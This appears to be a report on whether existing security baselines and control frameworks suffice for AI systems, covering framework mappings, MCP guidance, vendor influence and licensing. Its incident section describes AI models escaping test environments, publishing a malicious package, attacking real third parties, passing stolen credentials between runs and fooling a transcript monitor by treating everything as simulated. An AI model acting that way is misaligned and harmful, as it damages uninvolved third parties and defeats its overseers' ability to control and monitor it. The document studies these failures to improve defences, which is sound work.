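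The exercise can't show whether real victims would report. If they keep quiet because they fear lawsuits, a new body with no better protection will get no more reports than the old ones, and Congress could do more good by adding AI near misses to the 2015 Act. SAFE could supply some evidence on this if it goes ahead. The most useful measure in its first year would be how many near misses members reported that nobody outside the company would otherwise have found out about.

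## Whether AI systems need new controls

When a firm reports a near miss to an exchange like SAFE, somebody has to work out why the agent got as far as it did. If the firm neglected a control that every baseline already contains, it should implement that control properly. If the agent got past all the relevant controls even though they were working, somebody has to write a new one.

Much of the debate is about whether existing baselines have a category for AI risks. They usually do, but including a risk in a baseline doesn't mean the controls will prevent an attack. It is harder to determine whether an organisation that properly implemented every existing control would still suffer a given AI failure.

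### A map of 31 sources

Farinha (2026) answers the easier question in unusual detail in *AppSec Core*, a model of the security work that engineers do while they build and maintain an application. Its 75 control objectives state what must be true, for example that a team keeps an inventory of the outside software it depends on. The model also has 69 practices for reaching the objectives, 58 mechanisms such as scanners, and 57 artefacts, which are the records that show a team met an objective. These 259 elements fall into ten domains, including identity, supply chain and logging.

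Farinha took the model from a manual written over several years of consulting, then checked it against 31 outside sources. Ten of these are about AI: four documents on MCP, a framework from the EU's cybersecurity agency, MITRE's ATLAS, two OWASP Top 10 lists and two NIST publications.

Some sources were checked more thoroughly than others. For 20 technical sources, a script assigned each item to an objective using rules written for that source, and Farinha reviewed the result. About half of the mapped items inherited their objective from the heading above them. Six laws and industry standards were checked less thoroughly. For the last five AI sources, software compared their wording with the model's.

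Of the 202 objectives, practices and mechanisms, 194 linked to at least one source. Farinha made three changes, which added five objectives: three on keeping secure configuration baselines intact, one on managing security requirements, and one on making an application's output safe to display. None of the five is specific to AI, and the model needed no new domain.

The figure of 194 counts the parts of the model that outside sources support, not the AI risks the model covers. The five AI documents that Farinha mapped item by item are more informative about coverage. Of their 51 rows, 40 matched an objective, seven were headings or context, and four fell outside the model's boundary. Fifteen of the 40 matched objectives for identity and access, which fits Sander's argument that most of the remedy is access control. Farinha mapped tool poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a tool that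 an agent relies on, as a supply-chain risk like any other bad component.

The evidence from the other five AI sources is weaker. Of their 404 items, 66.1% resembled an existing element closely enough to count, below the 70% threshold Farinha had set beforehand. Several language models reviewed the remaining 137 items, and Farinha corrected their work. The review concluded that all of them could fit within existing elements. Even the 66.1% is generous, because in a small spot check Farinha judged 63% of such automatic links to objectives wrong, compared with 17% of the curated links.

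The model's boundary also makes a new domain less likely. It excludes work that is mainly the organisation's responsibility, such as supplier contracts, staff training and notifying regulators, along with physical security and general IT operations. A contract clause requiring a model provider to warn customers before an update would therefore be out of scope, even if it were important. The rule for changing the model probably matters more, since only four of the 51 AI rows fell outside the boundary. A new objective normally needs three independent sources and a new domain needs four, so a danger that only one research group has described will rarely be added.

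Farinha acknowledges having written the manual, built the model, made the mappings and decided on the changes alone, and calls an independent review of the mappings the most important next step. One partial check uses the cross-references to other documents that NIST publishes for its secure software development framework. Farinha's mappings put both items in a cross-reference under the same main objective in 42.8% of 138 pairs, far above the 8.7% that Farinha got by shuffling the pairs at random. The check can't cover the five AI documents that Farinha mapped item by item, because the NIST framework dates from February 2022, before any of them.

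Even a perfect mapping would not show whether existing controls are enough. Prompt injection, for example, fits under "handle untrusted input safely" but still has no complete fix. Farinha warns that an application could meet every objective and still be insecure.

### The gaps that the Coalition for Secure AI found

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is a project of technology and security companies under the standards body OASIS Open. Its review of existing frameworks, *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2025), had leads from Cisco and Trend Micro, editors from Anthropic and IBM, and contributors or reviewers from Amazon, Dell, Google, PayPal and the AI security firm Adversa AI. Several of these companies sell security products and stand to benefit from the paper's finding that AI security products are urgently needed, though the gaps it identifies may still be real.

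CoSAI argues that frameworks built for ordinary software miss three things about AI. Some weaknesses appear only when people interact with a system, so nobody can find them by inspecting it beforehand. A model treats untrusted text as both data and instructions. The same version of a model can also give different answers depending on its settings, a random seed or the earlier conversation, so people can infer less from a version number than they can with other software.

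The review then finds fault with particular frameworks:

- NIST's AI Risk Management Framework helps organisations identify risks but gives them little practical help in reducing them.
- CISA's Zero Trust Maturity Model, which is about checking every request instead of trusting whatever is inside the network, leaves out AI.
- MITRE's ATLAS catalogues attacks on AI without matching defences.
- OWASP's Top 10 for language models is practical but too narrow for other kinds of AI.
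- A matrix from Amazon's cloud business divides responsibilities between provider and customer but has few technical details.
- MIT's AI Risk Repository lists more than 1,000 risks with minimal guidance on what to do about them.

Most of these complaints are about missing instructions rather than missing controls. Some are also out of date, since the review came out in July 2025, before the CIS guides and ETSI's European Standard. CoSAI's own priorities are fairly traditional too. It wants organisations to invest in an inventory of their AI systems, incident response, threat modelling (working out in advance how someone might attack) and zero trust. It also asks for "framework convergence, not proliferation", which is similar to CIS's position.

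CoSAI makes its best case for new controls in incident response. After a malware infection, a team can isolate the computer, remove the malware and check that the machine is clean. If a model has started to leak confidential data in its answers, there is no infected computer to isolate. CoSAI recommends throttling access to the model, filtering its output and saving the prompts and answers as evidence. The team then has to find out which decisions the model influenced and monitor its behaviour over time before trusting it again.

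### Failures without a patch

Krell argues for SAFE on the grounds that agent failures often have no patch and no vulnerability number. This is also an argument for new controls, and a good reason to rely more on some old controls and less on others. Muncaster reports that Krell also says these failures vary from one run to the next, so defenders have no signature to match. If so, patching, vulnerability scanning and malware detection are of little use against them. Permissions, isolation and human approval can still help because they don't need a signature. For example, a file server can refuse an agent's request without knowing whether a hidden instruction, a bad plan or a random slip produced it.

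Prompt injection changes what an auditor can conclude. Cheah (2026), in *Understand How AI Systems Can Be Attacked, and Defend Them*, argues that security teams can offer only statistical assurance against it, with wide uncertainty. If an attack works twice in every 1,000 attempts, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 1,000 emails has about an 86% chance of at least one success.

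Some agent failures can be patched. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a sealed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They escaped through previously unknown flaws in a server that stores software packages. OpenAI had reported an earlier flaw in the same product to its maker. Many agents also shared one login to that server, and when a monitoring tool raised an alert in late June, the on-call staff decided that the test didn't need to stop. Patching, separate logins and a stricter incident procedure are ordinary remedies for these problems. A less ordinary problem was that agents in separate runs used the server to pass messages and stolen logins to one another, and the people leading the response didn't see how much this mattered until later.

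### Claude models in real systems

Anthropic's incidents allow a closer comparison, because the company replayed them with details changed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three in July, and in September the company added a fourth and a much longer analysis. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a configuration error in an outside partner's test environment.

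- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public store for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security vendor's database.
- In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target.
- An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule, and broke into an unrelated system nearby. It stopped after recognising a real company's name.
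- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut itself off from its target. It tried eight times to give up, but the command for ending the task didn't work, and it went on to break into a third party's machine.

Most of the causes have a familiar remedy:

| What went wrong | Ordinary control | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| The test machines could reach the internet | Block outgoing connections by default, and check this before every run | Would have prevented all four incidents |
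| The instructions didn't list the permitted targets | A written scope, like the one a human penetration tester gets | Stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the latest message, but in 40% when it came three turns earlier |
| Targets became unreachable, and one stop command failed | Test the exercise and the stop command first | Given a working way out, the research model took it in every replay from the point where its target vanished |
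| Nobody was watching the runs live | Monitoring that can halt a run | New live monitors reliably catch this behaviour |
| Some victims had weak passwords or pages that needed no login | Basic access control | Would have blocked the simple methods that the models used |

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. It now asks partners for most of the controls in the table, and wants them to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims about the environment. If a configuration error leaves the internet reachable, the instruction still applies, whereas a false claim that there is no access gives the model a reason to think that whatever it reaches must be part of the exercise.

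The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concludes that the problem lay in the supply chain for evaluations, since one partner built all four environments. That explains how the models got out, but not why they behaved so differently afterward. Anthropic replayed the moment when Mythos 5 settled on its plan to publish the package. Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of replays, while the newer Opus 5 held back in all of them. Each replay covers only one step, but the environment was the same for both models.

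Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that the internet was real. It wrote in its reasoning that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet", then decided one step later that it was probably in a simulation. During the incident it treated about 1% of what it saw as evidence of a real system. When Anthropic showed the same material piece by piece to separate copies of the model, they judged 79% of it to be real. Clearer evidence made the model much more likely to write that the target might be real, but it went ahead about as often. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by that route.

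Ordinary baselines help little here, because they rely on the people with access having some judgement. A human tester who suspected that a target was real would be expected to stop and ask, and would probably fear going to prison. Opus 4.7's failure is closer to an old problem, because it knew that the company was real but treated being able to reach the site as permission to attack it. A notice forbidding access cut how often it acted against the site from about 69% to 23%, and a direct note from the operator cut this to zero.

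In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (a model not behaving as its developers intend). By September it had changed its mind and said it should have been slower to infer what the models believed from what they wrote. Both accounts come from the company that made the models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, agreed to investigate but doesn't seem to have published its findings.

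The incidents also showed a new way for log review, an old control, to fail. One of Anthropic's monitors reads transcripts afterwards, much as a security team reviews logs. It would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. But removing the reasoning won't always help, because the same monitor caught the research model only because that model had written down the harm it caused. A baseline could sensibly require checking transcripts both with and without the model's explanations.

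Training is perhaps the strongest candidate for a new control. Anthropic gives models deliberately impossible tasks and rewards them only for accepting failure. It left early versions of these exercises out of the final Mythos 5, partly because it feared making the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake. Customers can't do this training themselves and can only ask the developer for test results. In a simulated version of the incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. These rates don't predict what happens in normal use, because the test was designed to provoke bad behaviour and the models correctly identified it as a simulation. There seems to be no agreement on what rate a baseline should accept.

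Isolation isn't enough either, because many useful agents need the internet. Britain's AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times, and in ten runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and hadn't explicitly told them what they must not do with it. The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers and contained the incident within about an hour, so ordinary monitoring worked, but only after the agents had acted. A company that runs such an agent can list the sites and actions it permits, but has to rely on the model's judgement for anything the list doesn't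 cover.

### Recording which control failed

These incidents can't settle the dispute, because basic controls were missing or broken in nearly all of them. A test environment with an open internet connection doesn't show how well a closed one would have worked. The OpenAI case is better evidence, because its models defeated network controls that were in place, but it is only one case.

Better evidence would come from incident records in which reviewers list the controls that should have applied and note whether the organisation lacked each one, had set it up wrongly, or had it working when the failure happened anyway. Only failures of the last kind are good evidence that AI needs new controls. Two reviewers should classify each incident separately and publish how often they agree, a check that AppSec Core still lacks. The records should also include attempts that a control stopped, because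 records of successful attacks alone would make every control look useless.

The Linux Foundation said in August that the industry had no widely adopted framework for identifying recurring control failures, Muncaster reported. METR has proposed that AI companies systematically log agents' misbehaviour and investigate the most serious cases for root causes, according to The Decoder. Companies would probably have to pool their records to find enough serious cases, since Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe as the four it already knew about.

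Developers could get some evidence sooner by running the same exercise many times in a sealed copy of a company's network, switching on one control at a time, and counting both the agent's harmful actions and the legitimate tasks it still finishes. Models may behave differently if they recognise the simulation, so developers would need to check the results against real incidents. If permissions, isolation and a clear scope bring the harm close to zero, CIS is mostly right and organisations should concentrate on applying the controls they have. If serious harm continues with all three working, the transcripts of those runs would be a good starting point for new controls.

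## Whether consensus guidance can stay current and independent

If those transcripts do lead to a new control, volunteers have to agree on its wording, and the software it describes may change before they publish it. The people who could write the control fastest often work for companies that sell a product it would recommend.

### How long the documents took

MCP first shipped in November 2024, according to the trade news site PPC Land, and CIS published its guide to the protocol about 17 months later. The table compares that interval with others and lists the event that starts each one.

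| Document | Counting from | Published | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIS's MCP guide | MCP's launch, November 2024 | 20 April 2026 | About 17 months |
| CIS's MCP guide | CIS's announcement of the project, December 2025 | 20 April 2026 | About 4 months |
| AICM 1.1 | AICM 1.0, 9 July 2025 | June 2026 | About 11 months |
| MASWE 1.0.0 | The beta, mid-2024 | 17 August 2026 | About 2 years |
| ETSI's EN 304 223 | ETSI's technical specification, April 2025 | December 2025 | About 8 months |
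| ISO/IEC 27090 | The first working draft, 2022 | 14 October 2026 | About 4 years |

The two rows for CIS show how much the measured time depends on the starting point. CIS finished about four months after announcing the project, so it probably had not started writing for most of the 17 months. At ISO, the drafting itself took years.

The other intervals don't measure how quickly each body works either, since a short one can also mean that the body had little to change. ETSI's standard has the same number of provisions as the specification before it, and CSA's new version has only four more controls than the old one. OWASP's volunteers rewrote their whole list of mobile weaknesses, and testers could use the beta in the meantime. None of these figures measures how long a text stayed correct after publication.

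### What happened to one recommendation

MCP changes faster than any of these documents. The Model Context Protocol (2025) changelog records revisions on 26 March and 18 June 2025, and the project's blog lists two more, in November 2025 and on 28 July 2026, making four in 20 months. The CIS guide came out 99 days before the fourth, which Model Context Protocol (2026) called the largest since launch.

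The CIS guide warns against treating the session number in the MCP-Session-Id header as a login. The July revision of the protocol removed both the header and the sessions it identified. Each request now carries its own protocol version and client details, so any copy of a server can answer it, according to the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026). The advice is still correct for servers on an older revision, but it doesn't apply to those on the new one, where an auditor using an April checklist could waste time looking for the header.

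But the reason for the advice still holds. A server that needs to remember something between calls can now issue a handle, such as a shopping basket number, which the model passes back as an argument. Like a session number, a handle doesn't prove who sent a request. The model can also see the handle, so hidden text in a document might cause the model to reveal it or use a different one. CIS's rule that the server or gateway must authorise every request covers this case, but readers have to work that out themselves.

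Another change makes the rule easier to follow. Requests sent over the web must now name the method and the tool in their headers, so a gateway can decide whether to allow a call without reading its contents.

The MCP project published a release candidate and test software before the final version, so anyone maintaining guidance had some warning, though it would be unfair to blame CIS for failing to predict a redesign. If CIS's 90-day promise for new versions of Windows had applied to MCP, a revised guide would have been due by 26 October.

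### Ways to keep a text current

A baseline could keep its principles separate from technical details such as the session header. The main text could require that a server never accept a session ID as proof of identity, while an annex could name the header and be updated with each revision of the protocol. CIS does roughly this by covering MCP in a companion guide rather than in the Controls, and OWASP similarly separates its mobile controls from its tests. However, reviewers may debate the principles and only skim the annex, which is the part most engineers will follow.

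Readers can identify which text they have by its version number. The AICM has had releases between 1.0 and 1.1. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix v1* (2025) shows an update on 30 October 2025, and Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* lists the controls of one intermediate version. A contract that requires "the AICM" lets the supplier choose among these versions. CSA puts a notice on the old version's page with a link to the new one, which takes almost no effort and alerts readers who arrive from an old bookmark.

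Between versions, an open issue tracker lets readers find out about known faults before they are fixed, but it doesn't guarantee a fix. OWASP's *Project Policy* (2021) therefore asks projects to aim for at least one release a year. If a project becomes inactive, the foundation can remove its leaders and look for new ones, or close it. These rules protect against abandonment, but a yearly release is too slow for a protocol that had three revisions in 2025. A review whenever the underlying product changes would work better, with the yearly release as a fallback.

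Removing old items also matters, because every adopter has to keep checking an item even if it no longer protects anything. But sudden removal causes problems too. MCP's new deprecation policy gives users at least twelve months before a feature disappears, and the project has already applied it to the protocol's built-in logging. Baseline writers could similarly mark an item as outdated, give an end date, and never reuse its number.

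If a body also publishes its text in a machine-readable format, a program can compare two releases and list the differences. An administrator would then review a handful of changed controls instead of all 247. The program can only detect changes in wording, so someone still has to decide whether each one changes the requirement.

### How mappings go out of date

A mapping links particular versions of two documents, so a change to either can make it wrong. Bregkou labels CSA's comparison with AIUC-1 "Q2 2026". If AIUC-1 changes every quarter, as that label suggests, the comparison could be out of date within three months. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which links security controls to attackers' techniques, states that its mapping for CSA's older cloud matrix uses version 4.1 of the matrix and version 17.1 of ATT&CK, so readers can check whether either has since changed.

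Some errors are easy to find, such as a new control with no row in the old table or a deleted control whose row now points to nothing. An item that keeps its number while its meaning changes is worse, because every link still appears to work. Errors also accumulate when people chain mappings to save effort. If 90% of the rows in each of two mappings are correct and the errors are independent, only 81% of the combined results rest on two correct links.

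Even a new mapping depends on the judgement of whoever made it. Galvão, Coelho and Campos (2026), in *Complying with Cybersecurity Legislation*, worked through the EU's NIS2 directive for a large manufacturer and named subjectivity as one of the main challenges. Parts of the directive only advise governments to encourage a practice. A mapper must decide whether to list that practice as something the company should do, since a government might later make it compulsory. Two careful people could easily decide differently, so the table can change with the mapper even when both documents stay the same.

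### Checking mappings that a language model wrote

Comparing 247 controls with a framework of 100 items means considering 24,700 pairs, and few people want to repeat that after every revision. A language model can fill in the whole table in minutes, but it can also give a plausible reason for each row, which makes the errors hard to spot.

In July 2026, CSA published *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Voicu, 2026), which proposes a way to check such tables. Laura Voicu, co-founder of the Enterprise Risk Quantification Institute, had a language model sort 20 AICM controls into the categories of FAIR-CAM, which classifies controls by what they do. Some controls prevent, detect or respond to losses, some keep other controls working, and some support decisions. Sorting controls by function is harder than matching them by topic. A control that requires a policy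 on the security of model training sounds like prevention, but its job is to set expectations, so it belongs with the controls that support decisions.

Voicu ran five tests:

| Test | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | Compare the model's categories with a human expert's | Kappa of 0.847 (pass) |
| Valid output | Check the answers against 82 rules about which categories exist and fit together | No violations (pass) |
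| Agreement with another route | Compare 11 controls with published mappings that go through the CIS Controls | 7 of 11 agreed (fail) |
| Similar wording, different job | Present pairs of controls that share most of their words but belong in different categories | 3 of 8 pairs correct (fail) |
| Different wording, same job | Rephrase controls without changing their meaning | Category unchanged 79% of the time (marginal) |

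Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. If a model and an expert each put about 85% of controls in the same large category, they would agree on roughly 75% of controls even if they assigned them at random in those proportions. If they actually agree on 85%, they exceed chance by only 10 of a possible 25 percentage points, for a kappa of 0.4. Voicu uses these figures as an illustration and calls such a result near-random. That is a little harsh, but the 85% figure does make the agreement look stronger than it is.

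Kappa is an average, so it doesn't show where the mistakes are. In the test with similar wording, the model often confused controls that assess a threat with controls that resist one. A company's gap analysis might then list a defence against attacks on its model when the company only has a procedure for writing reports about them. A few such errors could matter more than dozens that confuse two kinds of policy.

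The failure on the third test is harder to interpret because the published mappings could be at fault. Voicu attributes the four disagreements to ambiguity in how the same control is interpreted in different mappings.

The trial was small, and three correct pairs out of eight are compatible with a true success rate of about 10% to 75%. Voicu doesn't name the language model, so another one might do much better. Voicu argues that a model should agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, but the trial used only one human expert, so it couldn't measure agreement between people. A higher kappa of 0.924 measures agreement among the expert and three runs of the same model, and those runs would tend to agree with one another even when they were wrong.

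The sensitivity to rewording is a problem for regenerating mappings automatically. CSA refined the wording of its controls in version 1.1. If a model changes its answer for about one rephrased control in five, a new table could differ from the old one in many places where no requirement has changed. It would be safer to keep the old rows, run the model only on the controls that changed, and have a person check every row where the category changed. Farinha's spot check for AppSec Core supports this caution, since most of the automatic links he checked were wrong.

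### Vendors who write the guidance

Astrix, the main author of two of CIS's three AI guides, sells products that manage the credentials agents use.

There is a good case for letting such companies write guidance. They see many customers' systems, while a volunteer at a single firm may never have seen an agent with dozens of forgotten keys. In CIS's announcement, Cequence co-founder Shreyans Mehta says the guides record what his company learned from deploying agents at very large enterprises. Vendors can also pay people to write, which is probably one reason CIS could publish within about four months of its announcement.

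A vendor can benefit from guidance without writing anything false if it emphasises the problem its product solves. Astrix's Sander says the company focuses most on the rule that a model's output never authorises an action, and describes agents' credentials as where "agent risk becomes enterprise risk". The advice is sensible, but securing those credentials is also Astrix's business. Readers can compare this emphasis with the views of people who have nothing to sell. David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also prefers limiting what a system can do over filtering what it reads, so CIS is probably right to prioritise access control. Advice that appears only in vendors' documents deserves more suspicion.

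NowSecure has a similar position in OWASP's mobile project. Its employee Holguera co-leads the project and led the rewriting of the testing guide. According to an earlier NowSecure article, the company's staff contributed more than 320 proposed changes and 230 reviews. These figures measure activity rather than influence, and the company gives no totals for the whole project. Still, reviewers help decide which of other people's proposals are accepted.

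NowSecure's product tests apps against the same documents. When OWASP published the final list of weaknesses in August, NowSecure could advertise that its platform already used the new numbers. The work was public on GitHub, so rivals could have followed it, but keeping up was probably easier for the company whose engineer organised the numbering.

The tests in a standard could favour a vendor. A company that sells automated testing gains when a standard consists of checks that a machine can run from outside. OWASP moved towards such checks in the 2023 rewrite of its mobile standard, and NowSecure, one such company, says it contributed. There is no sign that NowSecure pushed for the change to help its sales, and checks that anyone can repeat clearly benefit the public. Still, it would be reassuring if people from outside the testing business had the final say on which checks to drop.

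Sponsorship raises a milder version of the same worry. In September, OWASP announced its 2026 list of risks for language-model applications together with four new sponsors: F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo. Nothing suggests that a sponsor paid to have a risk included, but readers who see the list and the sponsors in one headline may wonder. OWASP could easily have announced them separately.

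### What the rules require people to disclose

The Center for Internet Security's (CIS) rules for contributors are mainly about ownership. The *CIS Workbench Terms of Use* requires contributors to credit everyone who helped and to get any permission they need from their employers, but it doesn't require them to state what those employers sell. CIS names Astrix and Cequence prominently on the AI guides, so readers can look up what those companies sell, but they may not be able to tell who employs a volunteer who files a ticket on a benchmark.

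OWASP treats project leadership as personal and separate from any employer. Each project needs two to five leaders and holds elections if they can't reach consensus on who should lead. The policy doesn't prevent several leaders from working for the same company.

OWASP's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024) appears much stricter, because it requires every participant to declare any conflict and step away from the discussion and the decision. But its detailed procedures cover only directors, officers, staff and members of committees with powers from the board, and they define a financial interest in terms of dealings with OWASP itself, such as a contract. A project leader who drafts a test that their employer sells is therefore covered by the general duty at most. Applied literally, that duty could exclude Holguera, a co-chair, from much of the project, and OWASP would lose one of the people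 who know the material best.

OWASP has more specific rules for the companies it recognises as top contributors to the mobile documents. They must report their contributions every year, and donations don't count towards the status. OWASP can revoke the status if a company presents it as an endorsement.

The formal bodies require a vote by organisations that didn't write the text, which OWASP does not. But CEN and CENELEC keep their drafts confidential, so the public can't see whose employee proposed a clause, while on GitHub anyone can look up who changed a line. It would be useful to combine the two approaches by printing beside each recommendation who proposed it and whether their employer sells something that meets it, then having somebody without such a product approve it. Experts could keep writing the guidance, and this would take far less effort than finding experts with no commercial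 ties.

### Who may reuse and correct the text

A reader who notices an outdated recommendation can report it to any of these bodies, but may publish a corrected version only if the licence allows it.

Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, lists OWASP's mobile standard under the Creative Commons BY-SA 4.0 licence. Anyone may change the text and sell the result, as long as they credit the source and release their version under the same licence. OWASP requires open licences for all its projects and accepts that people may use the material to start a rival project.

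The Center for Internet Security (CIS) is stricter. Its *Terms of Use for Non-Member CIS Products* place the benchmark PDFs under a licence that permits changes for non-commercial purposes, but the licence for the Controls and their guidance documents doesn't allow anyone to distribute a modified version. The terms also forbid derivative works of any of these products "except as otherwise expressly permitted". The benchmark licence seems to give that permission, but a cautious company would ask CIS first.

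| Text | Publishing a corrected version | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's mobile standard | Allowed, with credit and under the same licence | Allowed on the same conditions |
| CIS benchmark PDFs | Unclear: the licence allows it for non-commercial use, but the added terms restrict it | Needs permission |
| CIS Controls and guidance | Not allowed | Needs permission |

When MCP dropped its session header in July, an outsider could write separately about the problem but couldn't circulate a corrected copy of the CIS guide. If the same item had been in an OWASP document under a Creative Commons BY-SA license, someone could have published a corrected copy the same day.

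The Center for Internet Security (CIS) has reasons to restrict altered copies of its guidance. If a dozen were in circulation, some of them wrong, it would be hard to know what "meets the CIS Controls" means. The *Terms of Use* for the Controls also require users to refer to the CIS website so that they find the latest guidance. CIS sells memberships that include the right to edit benchmarks for internal use, which presumably helps pay for the next version. The weakness of this arrangement is that everyone has to wait for CIS to update the guidance.

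Contributors to CIS keep the right to use their own words elsewhere if they don't present them as a CIS product. They give CIS a permanent, free licence to use and sublicense the contribution, which CIS has no duty to publish. A volunteer's paragraph could therefore end up in a paid product, while other volunteers may reuse it only for non-commercial purposes. OWASP asks contributors to confirm that the work is theirs or they have permission to submit it. A competitor of the contributor's employer may then sell a product that includes the work, which some employers will dislike.

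The same differences affect companies that build AI tools. Suppose a firm sells an assistant that rewrites security recommendations for each customer's systems. If the assistant adapts OWASP's mobile standard, the firm has to credit the source and share the adapted text. If it uses the CIS Controls, the firm needs approval, because the use is commercial and the assistant may be distributing modified material. CIS's terms don't mention language models, and it isn't settled whether a model's loose paraphrase counts as a modified version. A mapping that contains only item numbers is probably safer because it copies much less.

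One open-source tool avoids most of the problem. According to its MITRE documentation, the tool converts CIS benchmarks into another format without redistributing the content, and users have to log in to CIS WorkBench with their own accounts. An AI assistant could work the same way, fetching the current text from the publisher and telling the user which version it read. That would also help keep its advice current, since a model that learned the CIS guide in training could keep recommending checks on a session header that new MCP servers no longer have.

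## Whether baselines reduce security failures

The statement that a baseline works contains three claims: that organisations adopt it, that the adopters comply with it, and that compliance reduces harm. Each can be true without the next. For example, an AI assistant may fetch the latest guidance but not follow it when configuring a server, and attackers may still break into a server that follows all of it. People often cite evidence for one claim as if it supported another.

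### Adoption and compliance

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme, which isn't about AI, has much better adoption figures than any AI baseline. The scheme is about ten years old and covers five areas of ordinary technical controls. An organisation completes a verified self-assessment, or pays for the Plus level, which adds independent testing. At the end of February 2024, just over 31,000 of more than five million eligible organisations held a certificate, or fewer than 1%, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. Computer Weekly reports that 30% of businesses in a government survey said they adhered to the scheme, up from 23% a year earlier. The survey figure is higher, but it relies on what businesses say about themselves rather than on a count of certificates.

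Contracts seem to drive much of the adoption. In the *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which DSIT commissioned from a research firm, 35% of users said they first certified mainly because government contracts required it. AI baselines have barely reached that stage. By late January 2026, only three suppliers were at Level 2 of the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI.

An organisation can adopt one standard and still lack basic controls that another requires. DSIT surveyed 53 organisations that had an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate but no Cyber Essentials certificate, and 42% said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls. The sample is small, but these organisations had already passed an audit of their security management.

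Outsiders can sometimes measure compliance without asking developers. For example, a researcher could download a few thousand phone apps, look for model files, and check whether ordinary tools can open them. They could also alter a file and see whether the app still loads it. This would show how many developers protect their models, but not how many models thieves have copied or what the copying cost.

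### Putting CIS rules in the prompt

Companies increasingly use AI to write the instructions that set up their servers, so an AI model may have to follow a benchmark. Konala, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on this task in *Evaluating and Preventing Security Smells in AI-Generated Ansible Code*. Ansible configures machines from written instructions, and a "role" is a reusable package of those instructions. The models wrote roles for Tomcat, a web server, and MongoDB, a database. The researchers compared these roles with 246 that people had published in a community library.

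First, each model wrote a Tomcat role without security guidance. All 16 roles had "security smells", which are signs of weak security such as passwords written into the code. The researchers also asked each model whether its code followed recognised standards. The seven models that cited suitable standards scored slightly lower for security, on average, than the six that said they followed none, so a model's claim of compliance appears to be poor evidence that its code is secure.

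The researchers then put the rules into the prompt. These were the Level 1 items from the CIS benchmarks, 21 for Tomcat and seven for MongoDB, along with good practice for Ansible. They chose CIS over the US military's STIGs because CIS benchmarks are aimed at commercial systems. The prompt marked each rule as mandatory, dependent on context, or something to avoid. One mandatory rule was to set Tomcat's shutdown port to -1, which disables the port so that nobody can use it to stop the server.

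Twelve of the 16 models failed to produce usable code that satisfied the constraints. The researchers deployed the other four models' roles in test environments and ran CIS's own scanner on them:

| Source of the role | Tomcat items passed | MongoDB items passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 95.2% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| Pixtral Large | 47.1% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.1% | 85.7% |
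| Best human-written role | 23.8% | 42.9% |

Konala and colleagues describe all four models as generating compliant code, but this overstates the result for a Tomcat role that passed 38% of the items. The comparison with people also isn't quite fair, because the models had the list of rules that the scanner would check, while the library's volunteers may never have aimed at the CIS benchmark. A better comparison would give human engineers the same list.

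The study also gives CIS scores only for the code written with guidance. It gives a general quality score for the earlier code, so it doesn't show how much the rules themselves raised CIS compliance. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably follow a list of 21 rules much more reliably. The results still show that a capable model can turn a benchmark into a largely compliant server in one attempt. Nobody attacked the servers, and the researchers note that compliance doesn't guarantee security.

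### The rise from 77.4% to 93.0%

A second experiment came closer to measuring harm, because it tested whether the code had weaknesses an attacker could use. Farinha (2026) argues in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* that people may blame a model for insecure code when nobody told it what security the task needed. The experiment gave models requirements from Farinha's own manual, which was also the basis of the AppSec Core mapping study. A program chose the requirements that seemed to apply to each task. It supplied no sample code and had no information about the tests.

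The main result comes from DualGauge, a public set of programming tasks with security and functional tests. Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.7, wrote programs for 59 Python tasks, once from the task alone and once with the requirements added. Software ran the programs, and another language model, GPT-4o, judged the results. Programs written without the requirements passed 77.4% of the security tests (287 of 371), and those written with them passed 93.0% (345 of 371). The number of programs that passed all their security tests rose from 26 to 46.

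Some gains were large. In log injection, an attacker adds false entries to a program's records. The programs passed none of the nine tests for this without the requirements and all nine with them. But about half of the tasks accounted for all of the overall gain.

A program also has to work, so Farinha had chosen a stricter main measure in advance, the number of programs that passed all the security and functional tests. That number rose from 12 to 18, a difference that could plausibly be chance (p = 0.109). The number that passed all the functional tests fell from 25 to 20.

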